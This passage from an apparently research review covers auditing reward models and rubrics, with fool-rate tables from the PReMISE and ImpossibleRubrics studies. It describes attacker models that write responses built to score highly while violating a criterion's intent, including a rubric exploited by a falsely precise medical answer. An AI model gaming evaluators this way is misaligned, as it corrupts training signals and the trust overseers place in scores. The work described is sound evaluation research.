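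Other researchers have automated the search for biases that nobody has thought to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases in plain English and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B often preferred responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and keeps those that pass tests on edited responses. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language.

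Auditors with access to a reward model's weights can also look inside it. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns which attributes of a response affect the score and edits only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a number. Averaged over five reward models, one version improved results on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that simple linear corrections like this work for some biases but not others. Researchers can probe an open-weight judge too, but its verdict may depend on hundreds of tokens of its own reasoning.

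With these methods, trained reward models are easier to audit when auditors want to measure how scores behave across many ordinary responses. A written standard helps auditors decide which of those scores are wrong. For example, an auditor may find that a reward model adds two points for a safety warning, but without a stated standard it's unclear whether that is a bias or what the labellers wanted.

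### Auditing under search

An audit under search needs someone to try to fool the scorer. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, included such an attempt in a four-part audit of rubrics meant for many prompts:

- **Structural adequacy** measures whether each criterion is clear, covers a single behaviour and gives a judge something it can check.
- **Reliability** measures whether scores stay the same across judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criteria.
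- **Preference fit** measures how well the rubric captures human preferences, including how accurately a judge using it predicts people's choices.
- **Adversarial robustness** measures how often a bad response can get a high score.

For the last part, a language model read a criterion and wrote a response meant to score well on it while violating its intent. A judge scored the response, and a separate verifier, which saw neither the score nor the attack strategy, decided whether it was an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attacks that scored at least 7 out of 10 and the verifier labelled exploits.

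| Source of rubric | Agreement between judges (α) | Verdicts that change on repeat | Accuracy on human preferences | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Constitutional AI* | 0.56 | 38% | 67.5% | 52% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 26% | 68.2% | 50% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 26% | 65.0% | 46% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 35% | 68.1% | 44% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28% | 68.2% | 33% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 14% | 68.7% | 30% |

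*Averages over four preference datasets; accuracy is also averaged over three judges. α is Krippendorff's alpha, here with 1 as perfect agreement.*

Roy and colleagues conclude that no unrepaired source was simultaneously reliable, predictive of preferences and robust. AgentEval, which writes a few general criteria from a description of the task, came closest. It had the highest agreement, the second-lowest fool rate and nearly the best accuracy. But a third of the attacks on it worked, and more than a quarter of its verdicts changed on a repeat run.

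*Inverse Constitutional AI* had the second-highest agreement between judges and the highest fool rate, so an audit of ordinary use can miss weaknesses that appear under search. Auto-Rubric was the hardest to fool, but only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt on the dataset where the researchers measured how often they applied. This may partly explain why it was hard to fool, since an attacker has little to exploit in a criterion that doesn't apply.

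Roy and colleagues think their unrepaired criteria were easy to exploit because the precise wording gave the attacker a clear target. Editing the criteria reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely affected agreement. They call their fool rates a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more exploits. But people agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits the verifier identified. If that share applies to every rubric, the true rates for these attacks are about a quarter lower.

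*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics that language models write for individual tasks. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. Each task also has a certificate, hidden from the model writing the rubric, that lists what an answer may and may not claim. Claude Opus 5 read each generated rubric and wrote an answer to maximise the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored that answer alongside a fixed honest one. An answer counted as an exploit if it scored at least as high as the honest one and another instance of Opus 5 judged that it violated the certificate.

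One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so one criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%. That answer scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge had applied the rubric correctly. The fault was in the rubric's wording, and a knowledgeable reader could have found it without training a policy or running an attack.

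Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics with an exploit ranged from 8% when Opus 5 wrote them to 26% when GPT-5.4-mini did. On 45 harder tasks, it ranged from 36% to 98%, but the researchers had selected these tasks because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics written to match the certificates had no exploits on the same 45 tasks. This shows that better text can stop these attacks without a better judge, although the result is partly circular because the same certificates defined both a good rubric and an exploit.

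The rates measured in an audit under search can also depend heavily on which model setup checks for violations, even when the text, judge and attack are the same. For one set of 45 rubrics, Qin and colleagues kept the attacks and scores fixed and changed only the setup that checked answers against the certificates. The exploit rate was 33.3% with one setup, 75.6% with another and 66.7% with a third.

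Neither study attacked a trained reward model in the same way, so we can't tell from their fool rates which kind of reward is more robust. With a trained reward model, auditors can score far more candidate responses and have people check the quality of the highest-scoring ones. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a reward model's own scores to guide a search for its failures, without listing likely biases in advance. They report that correcting those failures made the model more robust.

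Written criteria have different advantages. They give an attacker specific targets, let auditors tell a faulty criterion from a judge's misreading, and let developers monitor the self-internalization gap during training. But the attacks in all of these audits were either single responses or searches against a fixed scorer, and a policy that trains for a thousand steps can find failures that the audits missed.
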